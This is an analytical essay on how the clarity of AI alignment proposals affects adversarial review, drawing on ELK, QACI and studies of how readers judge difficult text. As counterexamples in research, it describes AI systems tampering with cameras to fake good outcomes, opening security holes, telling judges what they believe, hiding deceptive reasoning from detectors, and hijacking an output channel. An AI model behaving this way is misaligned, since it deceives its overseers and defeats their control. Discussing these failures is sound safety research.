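# How ease of analysis affects which alignment proposals get refuted

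## What adversarial review of alignment proposals is, and two complaints about it

AI alignment is the field of research on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. An alignment proposal describes a way to build or train a system so that it does this. It may be a training recipe, a rule for supervising the system while it runs, or a complete design. Proposals range in length from one sentence to hundreds of pages of mathematics.

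Adversarial review means testing a proposal by inviting critics to find a counterexample, which is a situation consistent with the proposal's own assumptions in which the proposal gives a bad result. A proposal is broken if critics accept that a counterexample works. It is unbroken if nobody knows of a counterexample, whether or not anybody has looked.

People have two complaints about adversarial review. One is that it favours obscure proposals, because critics can refute a clear proposal but not a vague one. The other is that it puts obscure proposals at a disadvantage, because critics ignore whatever they cannot analyse, so they never receive the criticism that might improve them.

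### Why critics argue on paper

Many alignment proposals concern AI systems more capable than any that exist, so nobody can test the proposals on those systems. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), three researchers connected with the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), explain why they don't wait until such tests are possible. They worry that a strategy that works for AI of roughly human ability, such as one that relies on the AI being unable to outsmart people, could fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to devise a replacement. Clear warnings might arrive only when the danger is already close.

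Reviewing a proposal on paper is also fast. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano says it is often easier to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to work out how the algorithm behaves in practice. He doesn't offer this as a substitute for experiments. He thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight is coming and that empirical work is all that matters. Even if the theory succeeds, he expects the applied work to be orders of magnitude larger.

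### One round of builder and breaker

Christiano and his co-authors describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker invents a test case, a hypothetical but possible world in which the strategy might fail. The builder says how they hope the AI will behave in that world, and the breaker describes a bad behaviour that the same training could produce instead. The builder can object that the breaker's world makes no sense, and can ask for more detail about it. If the objection succeeds, the breaker must find another case; otherwise, the builder must find another strategy. One person can play both roles, as Christiano mostly does in his essay. ARC later opened the builder's role to outsiders in a prize contest.

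One of the essay's examples starts from training by human feedback. The AI watches the world through cameras and controls some machinery. Developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. In use, the AI searches for the plan whose predicted video should earn the best rating.

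In the failure story, the model that predicts the videos comes to represent the world more accurately than the people who rate them do. Some of the available plans gain influence in ways no human viewer could notice, then use that influence to tamper with the cameras. The faked footage can look better than any future the AI could really bring about, so the search settles on one of those plans. Christiano thinks something like this is pretty likely eventually but far from certain. By his standard, he can reject the proposal and look for a better one simply because the story doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world. To check that the story is coherent, he adds detail. For example, the AI might alter some configuration files to open a security hole, then send an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker.

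In the revised proposal, developers help the raters by training AI assistants to point out consequences of a plan that a human viewer would miss, an idea shared by a whole family of proposals. This answers the breaker's previous story, since an assistant could flag the configuration files. The breaker then offers another story, in which the predicting model has learned facts about events off camera, such as what code a distant computer is running, through a search too large to divide among assistants. The assistants can't get the knowledge they would need, the camera trick works again, and the builder has to start on a third proposal.

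Abram Demski, in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), prefers to see adversarial review as a cooperative game rather than a contest with a winner. In his view, both players are mapping the space of proposals, and each takes responsibility for a different kind of error. Presumably the breaker guards against accepting a bad plan and the builder against rejecting a good one.

### Why reviewers want few assumptions, written down

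Demski also describes the builder's goal, which he calls a robust plan. It is an argument for safety with at least five properties. Its assumptions are clearly stated, as plausible as possible, and as few as possible. Every step of the reasoning is sound, and the conclusion is a meaningful guarantee of safety rather than something true but useless.

Reviewers ask for few assumptions because each one is another way for the plan to fail. If each has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, an argument that needs two of them holds with probability 0.95² ≈ 0.90, and one that needs ten holds with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Real assumptions are rarely independent. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with an example that security engineers like to give. A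 nervous programmer encrypts a file of passwords, hides the key elsewhere on the disk, and perhaps encrypts that key as well. An attacker who has found a way to read the disk directly gets past every layer at once. The expert in the dialogue stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check but cannot turn back into the password. The expert has one assumption fewer to defend, because it matters much less whether an attacker can read the file.

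Fewer assumptions aren't always better, and the same expert concedes that two true assumptions are better than one false one. In a footnote, Demski imagines three assumptions and three separate safety arguments, each using a different pair. If any one assumption fails, one argument still holds, so the extra assumptions and arguments add some safety. He defines a plan's safety margin as the number of assumptions that can fail while at least one argument still holds, and warns that an author can easily inflate it by lowering the standard for what counts as an argument.

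According to Demski, the breaker has two jobs. One is to show that an assumption is implausible by describing a plausible case in which it is false. The other is to find holes, which are cases that fit all the assumptions and still end badly. Both jobs require the builder to write the assumptions down clearly. Otherwise, the builder can answer any case by saying that the proposal was never meant to work like that.

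### What makes a proposal easy to analyse

Analyzability is how easily a competent critic can work out what a proposal implies. Its three parts are how fully specified, how short, and how checkable the proposal is. People tend to use the word "clear" for all three, but a proposal can have one without the others.

The proposal "train the AI to be honest" is short, but it leaves open what data to train on, who judges the answers, and what should happen when the judges are wrong. It doesn't yet imply much that a critic could examine. A formal scheme with two hundred pages of definitions may contain an answer to every question, but few people will ever find those answers.

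Checkability is the easiest part to overlook. A mathematical rule can be short and fully specified but still hard to analyze. One such rule halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Nobody has proved that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 under this rule. Extra length can also make checking easier, as Alan Turing illustrated with a long addition in a talk on checking large programs. A checker given only the final sum must redo the whole calculation at one sitting, but a checker who also has the column totals and carries can verify each column separately. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, an essay on handing safety research over to AI systems, applies the same idea to large bodies of research. It proposes that developers present the research as a "locally verifiable" case, in which every claim rests on stated assumptions that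 have checkable support of their own. A person could then check samples of it without reading the whole.

### The escape argument

Nobody seems to have set out the first complaint in full; the pieces come from different people. Put together, they make what one might call the escape argument:

1. Critics refute a proposal by describing a case in which it gives a bad result.
2. To describe such a case, a critic has to work out what the proposal implies in it.
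3. The less analyzable a proposal is, the harder that is to do.
4. So if a clear proposal and an obscure one are equally flawed, critics are more likely to refute the clear one.
5. People who choose between proposals prefer the ones that critics have not refuted.
6. Therefore review tilts the choice towards obscure proposals, whatever their merits.

An early statement of the central idea comes from software. In *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, his 1980 Turing Award lecture, the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare said that there are two ways to design software. One is to make it so simple that there are "obviously no deficiencies", and the other is to make it so complicated that there are "no obvious deficiencies". He added that the simple way is far more difficult.

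Hoare's remark grew out of a dispute over the successor to the programming language ALGOL 60. In October 1965 he sat on the international committee that was choosing it. The committee had a draft by Niklaus Wirth that Hoare thought excellent, and a short, incomplete and, to him, rather incomprehensible document that described something more ambitious. The committee chose the more ambitious design. A year later, Hoare recalled, its experts still could not see the design's defects, and in 1968 it became ALGOL 68. Hoare was a partisan in the dispute and tells one side of it, but his story contains every step of the escape argument, including the one where people prefer the design whose faults they can't see.

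The claim that obscurity makes refutation harder also has support from within alignment research. Christiano reports that as an algorithm gets more concrete, it becomes easier to tell a story about how it fails. A builder who wanted only to avoid refutation would therefore stop filling in details, but Christiano makes his own algorithms concrete partly because it makes such stories easier to tell.

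The best evidence on the other side comes from cryptography. The expert in Yudkowsky's dialogue imagines an amateur who applies twenty clever-looking codes one after another, trusting that they can't all be breakable. In the expert's example, the US National Security Agency gives the result to an intern, who cracks it in an afternoon. Complexity does little to stop a skilled and determined attacker. *AI safety mindset* traces the amateur's mistake to imagining that an attacker will look at random-seeming bits and give up. But code-breakers have a reason to persist, and they know when they have succeeded because the message becomes readable. The critic of a tangled alignment proposal has neither advantage, and may well give up.

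Review might even cause some of the obscurity. A commenter on Demski's post argues that builders who keep retreating from speculative dangers end up in a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". On this view, plain reinforcement learning (training by reward) might have worked, and experiments could have settled the question, but the builder hears a plausible failure story and designs something complicated instead. Demski replied that the builder can contest the story with that kind of argument. He suspected that the fault lay in treating counterexamples as conclusive rather than in the method itself.

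### The neglect argument

The second complaint, the neglect argument, starts from the critic's limited time:

1. Critics choose what to review, and they can review only a little.
2. A proposal that is hard to analyse costs them more effort and offers less chance of a definite result.
3. So critics mostly leave such proposals alone.
4. Proposals improve mainly when criticism shows their builders what to fix.
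5. Therefore proposals that nobody can analyse go without review and do not improve, including any that have a good idea in them.

The limit on reviewing is real in software. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a sequel to the dialogue, the same expert remarks that OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, can't do a tenth of what the mainstream system Ubuntu does. Its developers can carefully review only so much code and keep only so many assumptions in mind. Alignment critics also have an excuse for skipping long papers, since Yudkowsky has compared such papers to the plans of inventors whose perpetual motion machines have grown too complicated for the inventors to keep track of the conservation laws.

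There is little evidence that this happens to good proposals. In *You won't solve alignment without agent foundations*, the writer regrets that only "a couple of people" are working on Vanessa Kosoy's highly mathematical research programme, which the writer thinks could succeed. The neglect argument predicts such a small number, but a shortage of money or suitable mathematicians, or honest doubts about the direction, would also explain it.

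The claim that criticism improves proposals looks sounder, at least where builders want to be criticised. Christiano and his co-authors start with a loose idea and let the breaker attack the whole category of proposals it covers. If the breaker can't find a counterexample to the whole category, the builder fills in details "to make the breaker's job easier".

### Does obscurity protect a proposal or bury it?

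Both arguments accept that obscure proposals receive less effective criticism, but they disagree about what happens afterwards. A builder who cares only about getting a proposal adopted should keep it vague if the escape argument is right and spell it out if the neglect argument is right.

Obscurity protects a proposal if funders or laboratories count the absence of a counterexample in its favour, but hurts it if they treat that absence as uninformative or as a bad sign. Hoare and his senior programmers took the harsher view after a failed software project, writing in their notes that unclear specification is one of the surest signs of a deficiency in the program.

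But both complaints can be true of the same proposal. If nobody tries to attack a proposal, it can go unrefuted for years without getting any better. Its defenders can cite the lack of refutations, while its critics have moved on to something easier to attack.

The two arguments probably apply to different kinds of obscurity. A short, unspecified proposal takes almost no effort to read and repeat, so it can gather supporters without ever giving critics anything to test, as the escape argument describes. A long formal proposal loses most of its readers early, including supporters, so it seems more likely to be neglected. ALGOL 68 only partly fits this pattern. The document that won over the committee in 1965 was short and incomplete, as one would expect, but the experts kept backing the later drafts even as each grew longer. Length may therefore do little harm to a proposal that already has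 supporters.

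## Which proposals get reviewed at all

Before critics can refute a proposal, someone has to decide to read it. At an academic journal, an editor asks referees to read each submission. Many alignment proposals appear instead as posts on internet forums, where nobody assigns the reading. Critics choose what to read and when to stop, so whether a proposal gets reviewed depends largely on how much work the review takes and what they gain from doing it.

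### What a review costs and what it earns

Reviewing a proposal mainly requires time. A critic might need an hour to understand a one-page training recipe and several weeks to understand a formal scheme with its own notation. A vague plan is quick to read, but the critic may then have to refute several interpretations of it.

Part of the reward for refuting a proposal is credit, and a refutation earns more credit when more people know the proposal. If only six people have read it, hardly anyone will notice even a clean refutation.

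As a rough model, suppose critics compare proposals by the credit they can expect for each hour of work:

expected credit per hour = (chance of finding a flaw that others accept × credit for finding it) ÷ hours needed

In an invented example, 500 people know a short proposal that takes 3 hours to review and gives the critic an even chance of success. Only 20 people know a formal scheme that takes 60 hours and gives the critic one chance in four. If credit is proportional to the number of people who know the proposal, a critic can expect 0.5 × 500 ÷ 3 ≈ 83 units of credit an hour from the short proposal and 0.25 × 20 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.08 from the formal scheme, a thousand times less. The scheme's difficulty accounts for a factor of 40, and its small audience accounts for the other factor of 25. So even if the scheme were rewritten in plain words, a critic would still be hard to find.

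Real critics also care whether a proposal might work, and a few would spend 60 hours on a promising scheme that nobody else had read. One frustrated builder suspects that such critics are rare. In a comment on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers discuss their work, the builder described posting summaries of how to solve parts of the alignment problem, hoping that somebody would correct them. Sometimes the builder knew of a flaw and a fix for it, but left out the fix, planning to add it once a critic mentioned the flaw. People mostly didn't offer corrections. The builder's profile page also offered $1,000 for changing the builder's mind. Nobody took up the offer, although another forum member replied that they had never seen it because they rarely look at profile pages. The builder now posts much less, partly because looking for flaws alone seems more efficient.

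The same comment offers an explanation based on status. Whoever solves alignment will be famous, which gives builders a strong motive to build but also blinds them to weak points in their ideas. Breakers have no comparable reward, because refuting people's ideas annoys them, and if most proposals are easy to break, breaking one is no sign of talent. Critics who do turn up therefore tend to say "that won't work" without describing a failure in any detail. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky is an exception because he has staked his reputation on alignment being very hard, which gives him a reason to keep refuting proposals.

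Another forum member with a background in computer security doubted that breakers go unrewarded. Yudkowsky gained much of his standing by breaking other people's strategies, and security has communities that rank and celebrate people who find flaws. Both could be right. Breaking seems to earn recognition when the breaker or the thing they break already has an audience, and the frustrated builder had neither kind of audience.

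Better evidence about this comes from scientific publishing. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, collected over 3,000 letters that leading journals published to criticise particular earlier papers. They ranked each criticised paper against others from the same journal, field and period by the citations it received in its first three years. If letter writers had chosen their targets at random, the average rank would have been around the 50th percentile. Instead, it ranged from 54.2 in *Physical Review Letters* to 67.7 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Criticised papers also tended to be more novel and to draw on more fields, but these effects were weaker and often shrank when the researchers compared papers with similar citation counts.

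Chen and his co-authors think the most likely explanation is that more readers means more chances for someone to notice a problem. They can't fully rule out that editors prefer to print criticism of famous papers, because they had no data on rejected letters. Citations also leave most of the variation unexplained. A model that used only citations to predict which papers would receive a letter scored 0.183 for PNAS and 0.030 for *Physical Review Letters*, on a scale from 0 to 1.

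The letters seem to have changed very little. In the three years after a letter, criticised papers gained citations about as fast as similar uncriticised papers, and their authors' later output didn't suffer either. For the general science journals, only about 10% of the papers that cited the target in the first years after a letter also cited the letter. For the physics journals, the figure was about 15%. So even a critic who publishes a substantial objection to a well-known paper in *Nature* can expect few people to see it.

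The study by Chen and colleagues supports the part of the neglect argument about attention, but it doesn't test the part about clarity. It did not measure how hard the papers were to follow, and every paper in the sample had already been accepted by a leading journal. A forum comment also takes far less effort to write than a published letter, so I expect alignment critics to have more freedom to pick obscure targets, but there is no comparable count of what they pick.

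In at least one case, critics organised around a well-known target. *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* concerns OpenAI's plan to use AI systems to help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares were thinking of writing up their views of the plan, and asked readers to write up their own first to avoid influencing them. One respondent spent about a week on it, and few little-known researchers could get that much of a stranger's time for their proposals.

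The same post calls for more concrete plans from companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. It accepts that they may have good reasons to leave some steps vague. A company might not want to reveal how to build more capable systems, or might fear that explaining a strange but good idea badly in public would put readers off it for good. Treating every gap as a sign of weakness would be unfair to such a company, but critics still can't review the steps it leaves out.

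### Yudkowsky's perpetual motion comparison

Critics can also save time by judging a plan before reading it closely. Yudkowsky did something like this in the comments under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, the essay on handing safety research over to AI systems. He asked for a short account of how humans who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones end up justifiably trusting an AI to give them good ones. He wanted the simple principle, without "a very large diagram full of complicated parts" in which a mistake would be hard to spot.

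Yudkowsky explained the difficulty with an imaginary case. In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy wants an AI that will tell it if its belief in AGI around 2050 comes from groundless thinking and social conformity. It may train the AI only on its own material, and whenever it holds an essay contest for criticisms of its views, its judges give the prize to a reassuring essay. An AI trained to win the judges' approval would presumably learn to reassure them too. Yudkowsky's general point is that developers can train a system to solve problems whose solutions they can check, but they need some further trick to get good answers they can't check. He wanted to know what that trick was.

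He then guessed that long, complicated papers that don't explain the key problem and the key solution up front are like perpetual motion machines whose inventors have lost track of the conservation laws. If an inventor instead makes a simpler mistake, and openly believes that one particular step breaks a law, a critic can point at that step. In the complicated machine, the critic would have to follow every wheel and weight to find where the energy supposedly comes from, and few people would bother, because physics already guarantees that the machine won't work.

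A commenter objected that alignment has no such guarantee, because the evidence for thermodynamics is vastly greater than the evidence that any particular approach to alignment is impossible. The commenter also doubted that anyone will ever prove such an impossibility, since neural networks are so messy and flexible that it is hard to prove anything about their behaviour. Without such a law, the commenter argued, nobody is entitled to reject a plan for failing to meet some supposed requirement.

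Yudkowsky answered that he had never claimed thermodynamics forbids getting behaviour one doesn't know how to verify, and that he was asking what the plan was for getting it. Another commenter elaborated that the comparison was only meant to point out that people who propose perpetual motion machines tend to offer complicated schemes that never deal with the central difficulty.

I think this answers the objection, but it also weakens the comparison as a reason to stop reading. A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without reading the design because every such machine fails. If the comparison is only about missing central ideas, the reader can't be as sure, because a paper may not state its central idea until page forty. The idea's absence from page one is still evidence against the paper, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often good plans are badly introduced.

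A second critic of the essay made a similar complaint. They thought the central problem was what to do after catching an AI in deceptive reasoning, since training against the detected signs may teach it to hide them better. They compared the essay to a guide to building a nuclear reactor that describes the cooling towers and the colour of the bikeshed but never explains how to stop the uranium from going critical. The essay's author was sympathetic, but said they had deliberately left this problem for later posts because few people agree that it is the central one, and it had seemed worth establishing that first.

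### How a short version changed the discussion

In the author's summary, developers would create an AI that faithfully simulates a top human researcher working for three months. Copies of it would then create a simulation of six months' work, and so on through twelve and twenty-four months to many decades. Each step would be small, so each simulated researcher would mostly have to check that the next one was not faking good intentions. The author described the proposal in more detail than seemed necessary, believing that concreteness helps people find where they disagree.

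Objections came quickly. Yudkowsky, whom the author had used as the example of a researcher to simulate, replied that an AI trained to imitate him that well would itself become dangerous. Another commenter objected that many copies working for three months can't always match one person working for six, because some calculations have to happen in sequence, and claimed that the research organisation Ought had once tried roughly this and made no progress. The author conceded that the scheme was probably far from the best one and was meant mainly to illustrate how safety might be maintained through several handovers. The author actually expected developers to train AI on tasks with checkable answers and add some fine-tuning with human oversight at the end.

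The commenter called this "a much more useful answer" and summarized it further as the hope that good performance on easily checked tasks would carry over to a task nobody can easily check. The summary left open why it would carry over. The author accepted most of it, though not the emphasis on easily checked tasks, and said that their disagreement was probably about the final fine-tuning step. This short exchange produced a definite question, which the comments on the long essay had not done before Yudkowsky asked for the short version.

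Several of the objections were to an illustration that the author didn't really believe in. A summary makes a proposal easier to criticize, but some of the criticism applies only to the summary.

### The QACI plan

The question-answer counterfactual interval plan, or QACI, is a good test of how critics treat a complicated proposal. A person receives a question and records an answer some time later. The AI has a mathematically defined goal that depends on what the person would have answered to a different question. Linking many of these imagined questions is meant to let the person reflect for a very long time on what the AI should do.

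QACI is a precise proposal, but a careful critic would have to read much of the material on it to be sure that an objection was new. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson write the goal out as mathematics and believe that they have filled in most of the critical details. They present all of the mathematics at once, though, and they warn that the narrative explanation they recommend to newcomers isn't entirely up to date. *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* sorts the rest of the reading under at least eight headings, from how the AI would find the question and answer within its model of the world to the plan's view of metaethics, the study of what moral claims are.

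In one discussion of the plan, a commenter objected to the idea that nobody needs to examine clever schemes because they are doomed. The commenter agreed that almost all of them are, and called the rule "a Heuristic That Almost Always Works". But if the community relies on it instead of asking whether and how each scheme fails, the commenter argued, it is certain to miss one that would work. On this view, a security mindset means looking for flaws, which people stop doing when they assume the flaws are there.

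Others defended the rule, or something close to it. One replied that looking for flaws is only ordinary paranoia, and that a security mindset requires a very good reason to believe there are no flaws. This person respected the plan's author for trying but saw little use in producing flawed clever schemes, because they don't help anyone learn how to build robust systems. Another said that clever schemes have too many moving parts and assumptions, each a weakness that an intelligent adversary will seek out. The plan's author would have loved a plan without moving parts but didn't expect to find one, and thought QACI was no more complex than its rivals.

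The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. Someone deciding whether to rely on a plan should worry about how many assumptions it makes, for the reasons Demski and Yudkowsky give. A critic deciding whether to read it risks only a wasted week. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 plans in 1,000 contain a good idea. A critic who dismisses all 1,000 is right about 98% of them but misses all 20 that contain a good idea.

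Suppose the critic follows Yudkowsky's request and reads only the plans that explain their key idea up front. If four in five good plans do this and one in five bad plans do, the critic reads 16 good plans and 196 bad ones. That saves nearly 80% of the work and misses only four good plans. This rule is much better than dismissing everything complicated, but it depends on most good plans being easy to introduce, and a builder with a formal scheme might reasonably say theirs is an exception.

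QACI did receive some criticism of its substance. One critic imagined that, during one of the long simulated periods of reflection, someone builds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI works out that it is in a simulation, takes over the output channel, and returns an instruction to make as many paperclips as possible. The plan's author admitted that this was possible and wondered whether having a thousand simulated people check one another would help, but decided that the AI could probably hack them too. Elsewhere, one reader complained of inconsistent notation and excessive length, and another wanted to see the approach tried on easier problems first.

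None of these comments depends on a particular formula. The critic needed only a plain description of the plan to tell the paperclip story. It is encouraging that critics can attack the idea behind a complicated plan without mastering the mathematics, as long as the plan has a readable summary. Such criticism is less useful to a builder who wants to know whether the mathematics is correct.

### What readers make of text they can't follow

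Critics are a small part of the audience, and the escape argument also assumes that other readers, such as funders, managers and students choosing a research topic, don't think less of a proposal because they can't follow it. Psychologists and management researchers have tested how readers judge difficult text, but nobody seems to have tested this with alignment proposals.

The best-known demonstration is a lecture from the early 1970s. An actor, introduced as Dr. Fox with an impressive fake biography, spoke for an hour on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. The talk consisted of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. His audiences, 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, educators and other professionals in all, found it clear and stimulating, and none noticed that it was nonsense.

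Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, asked whether something similar happens with written research. He compared ten management journals on a standard readability score, based on sentence and word length, and asked 20 faculty members how prestigious each journal was. The journals that were harder to read had more prestige, with a correlation of 0.67. But the sample was small, and it ranged from *Administrative Science Quarterly* to *Supervisory Management*, which sounds like a magazine for working managers. Research journals might be both harder to read and more prestigious for reasons unrelated to bad writing.

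Armstrong also ran an experiment in which he rewrote the concluding sections of four published papers in simpler language. He wrote a harder version of two of them as well, and tried not to change the content of any. Each of 32 management faculty, most of whom had refereed for journals, read one version of every passage and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7.

| Topic of the passage | Easy version | Original | Difficult version |
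|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers who use several stores | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Paying people to answer mail surveys | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Marketing professional services | 3.5 | 3.6 | none |
| Decisions about waiting in queues | 2.9 | 4.6 | none |

The faculty rated the easy versions lower, and the difference was statistically significant. Armstrong calls this modest support for the idea that obscurity impresses people, but where a difficult version existed, readers rated it slightly below the original. His easy versions were much simpler than anything in the easiest journals, so the experiment shows a penalty for unusually plain writing, but it doesn't show that writers gain by being harder to read than others in their field.

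Mathematics may impress people more than long sentences do. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults online, all with postgraduate degrees and some experience of reading research. Each read two abstracts, one about food sharing in a foraging society and one about former prisoners looking for work, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, included an added sentence with an equation that came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in context.

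On average, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher. People with degrees in the humanities or social sciences gave it 6.6 extra points, and those with degrees in other fields, such as education, gave it 13.9. The 69 people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology gave it 1.3 points less, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read over 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

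Many people who read alignment proposals have technical degrees, like the group that the equation didn't impress, but I'm not sure that their training protects them in the same way. Eriksson didn't test why that group was different, but presumably they could tell that the equation was meaningless. A programmer who meets two hundred pages of unfamiliar mathematics can't tell whether it means anything, and is in the same position as the sociologist. Eriksson mentions a related study in which non-experts found psychological explanations more satisfying when they were padded with irrelevant neuroscience, while neuroscientists did not. Readers seem to need knowledge of the particular subject to avoid being misled, and almost nobody has that knowledge of a new formal scheme.

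Oppenheimer got the opposite result in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006). In his first experiment, 71 Stanford undergraduates each read an extract from an application essay for graduate study in English and decided whether to admit the writer. Some read the original, and others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced either every noun, verb and adjective or every third one with the longest synonym in a word processor's thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (certain to reject) to 7 (certain to admit), the originals averaged 0.67, the partly altered essays −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1.

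Swapping words by formula can produce clumsy prose, so he ran two more tests. In one, he gave 39 students one of two published translations of the same paragraph of Descartes, and they judged the author of the simpler translation more intelligent. In the other, he took the opening of a sociology dissertation abstract, chosen for its many long words, and simplified it by formula. The simplified version scored higher than the original, 4.80 against 4.26 on a 7-point scale, which suggests that readers weren't just reacting to the substitution itself.

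Armstrong's and Oppenheimer's findings probably conflict less than they seem to. Armstrong's professors judged the competence of research and marked down text much plainer than journals normally print, while Oppenheimer's students judged the intelligence of writers and marked down needlessly pompous text. Both groups may prefer writing that is about as difficult as they expect. If so, extra obscurity would not help a formal-looking alignment paper with readers used to formal papers, but a plain-language proposal might look amateurish to them.

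In the Descartes experiment, the author's name affected ratings more than the wording did, and this may matter more for alignment than the main result. Half of the students knew that Descartes wrote the paragraph, and half thought the author was anonymous. The famous name raised the rating by 1.8 points for the simple translation and 1.6 for the complex one. The simpler wording raised it by 0.9 points when Descartes was named and 0.7 when he wasn't. A well-known builder can get away with bad prose more easily than an unknown one. Yet unknown builders may be more likely to write it. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes studies by Zachariah Brown and colleagues in which people of low status within a group were more inclined to use jargon, apparently to make up for their position. If outsiders in alignment do the same, the people who most need a reviewer's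 time are also making their proposals harder to review.

In all these experiments, people had to rate a short text, whereas an alignment critic can stop reading. The results are therefore some evidence of how a funder who has to choose might judge an obscure proposal, but very little evidence of whether a critic will read it. None of the experiments gave readers hours to check the content or tested whether they would notice a serious error in it.

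Readers may be wrong to distrust a paper because it is difficult to read. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* compares the wording of social science papers with the results of 299 preregistered replications, in which researchers repeated earlier studies using methods they had committed to in advance. The wording helped predict which findings would hold up, even after controls for the design, the results and the authors. Papers whose findings held up tended to use complex, detailed and confident language, while those whose findings failed tended to be vague and to use persuasive devices such as a positive tone.

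Nobody has a list of which alignment plans worked on advanced AI, so the same comparison isn't possible for them. Still, a critic who skipped every difficult text in that sample would have missed many of the more reliable studies, whereas skipping the vague ones would have worked fairly well.

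## Restating a vague proposal so that it can be attacked

Refuting a vague proposal takes a long time because a counterexample to one version may not apply to another, and the number of versions grows quickly with each missing detail.

### Counting the readings

Take again the proposal to train an AI to be honest, and suppose that it leaves four choices open, each with three sensible options.

| Open choice | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
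|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the answers? | Crowd workers | Experts | Experts with AI assistants |
| What does the AI train on? | Exam questions | Users' questions | Questions that another AI writes |
| What happens when judges disagree? | The majority wins | A senior judge decides | Developers drop the question |
| What will the AI do in use? | Answer questions | Write code that people check | Act on its own |

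With three options for each of its four open choices, the proposal has 81 readings, and a fifth such choice would make 243. If the author can defend any of them, a critic has to refute them all. Suppose that every reading is flawed, and that a good critic has a 90% chance of finding the flaw in each, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 81 flaws is 0.9⁸¹, or about 1 in 5,000. Even if the critic had a 99% chance with each reading, the chance of finding them all would be only 44%. The author can therefore expect at least one flawed reading to go unrefuted.

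The readings share parts, so one counterexample can refute many of them. If crowd workers reward confident mistakes whatever the other three choices are, all 27 readings that use crowd workers fail. A failure common to all 81 readings would refute the whole proposal, and there may be one. On questions that the judges can answer correctly, an AI that reports what it knows gives the same answers as an AI that reports what the judges would believe. Training can't separate the two, and on harder questions the second AI will mislead people. Christiano and his co-authors call the problem of getting the first kind of AI "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). It arises for every option in the table, because some questions will always be too hard for the judges.

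Critics can't always find a failure common to every version of a vague proposal. In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long and complicated set of objections to Christiano's approach to alignment. According to a forum member who has summarised Yudkowsky's views, the objections were long partly because the approach could be interpreted in many ways. Every version looked doomed to Yudkowsky, but for different reasons. The same forum member says Yudkowsky often sees high-level plans where, depending on how the details are filled in, the system will be either too weak to be useful or too strong to be safe. Until the author settles those details, the critic has to write both objections and say which version each applies to.

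A refutation in this form is also hard to follow. A reader who finds that one branch doesn't apply may conclude that the whole refutation fails.

### Christiano's answer on digital neuroscience

During ARC's prize contest for ELK proposals, Christiano answered a vague proposal. ARC's running example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI may come to think in concepts that no human shares, and then even AI assistants can't explain to people what it knows. One reader suggested preventing this by scoring the AI higher in training if people doing "digital neuroscience", the study of its internal workings, had an easier time and found more interesting things. An AI with neurons that correspond to diamonds, robbers and sensors would score higher than one whose neurons match nothing familiar.

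The first respondent looked for a failure that would affect every version of the proposal. The best way of predicting the world might use concepts that humans can't follow. Developers who force their AI to use familiar concepts would then get worse predictions, and less cautious developers would overtake them. The reader objected that this argument seemed to rule out every approach, since they all move the AI away from whatever is simplest and fastest.

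The respondent answered with rough estimates of training compute. ARC imagines a predictor, which models the world, and a reporter, which answers people's questions about what the predictor knows. If training the reporter takes about 10% as much compute as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's compute raises the overhead only to 20%. Restricting the predictor's concepts could add far more. This answers the objection if the estimates are about right, but it shows a danger in looking for common failures. A counterexample that applies to every reading of one proposal can easily apply to every other proposal too, including good ones.

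Christiano instead went through the versions, beginning with the point that a lot depends on what the developers put into the score. If they only reward the AI when people find interesting things inside it, it will grow neurons that look interesting but needn't have anything to do with how it makes its decisions. The developers could ask for neurons that are connected to the AI's real computation, but Christiano knew of no definition of "connected" that would do what they wanted.

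Christiano granted that the idea might work if the digital neuroscientists were good enough at their job, or had good enough definitions. But then, he argued, most of the achievement would be their progress in understanding AI systems, which the proposal takes for granted. He thought counterexamples would be easy to find for any concrete version written down now, even one that relied on human judgement. If the proposal instead relies on the neuroscientists to think of something clever, he said, the counterexample is that "they don't think of anything clever". He offered to discuss concrete versions.

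He also said that for a version to succeed where the most efficient way of thinking is alien to humans, the builder needs an argument that for any alien model there is an equally capable one that humans can understand. Anyone who took up the idea later could start from that requirement.

### The burden of proof

Christiano's last counterexample would defeat any plan that depends on future research. A plan to cure a disease by hiring good biologists would fail in the same way, since the biologists might not think of anything. The counterexample shows only that the builder hasn't yet given a reason to expect the neuroscientists to succeed, and it gives no evidence that they will fail.

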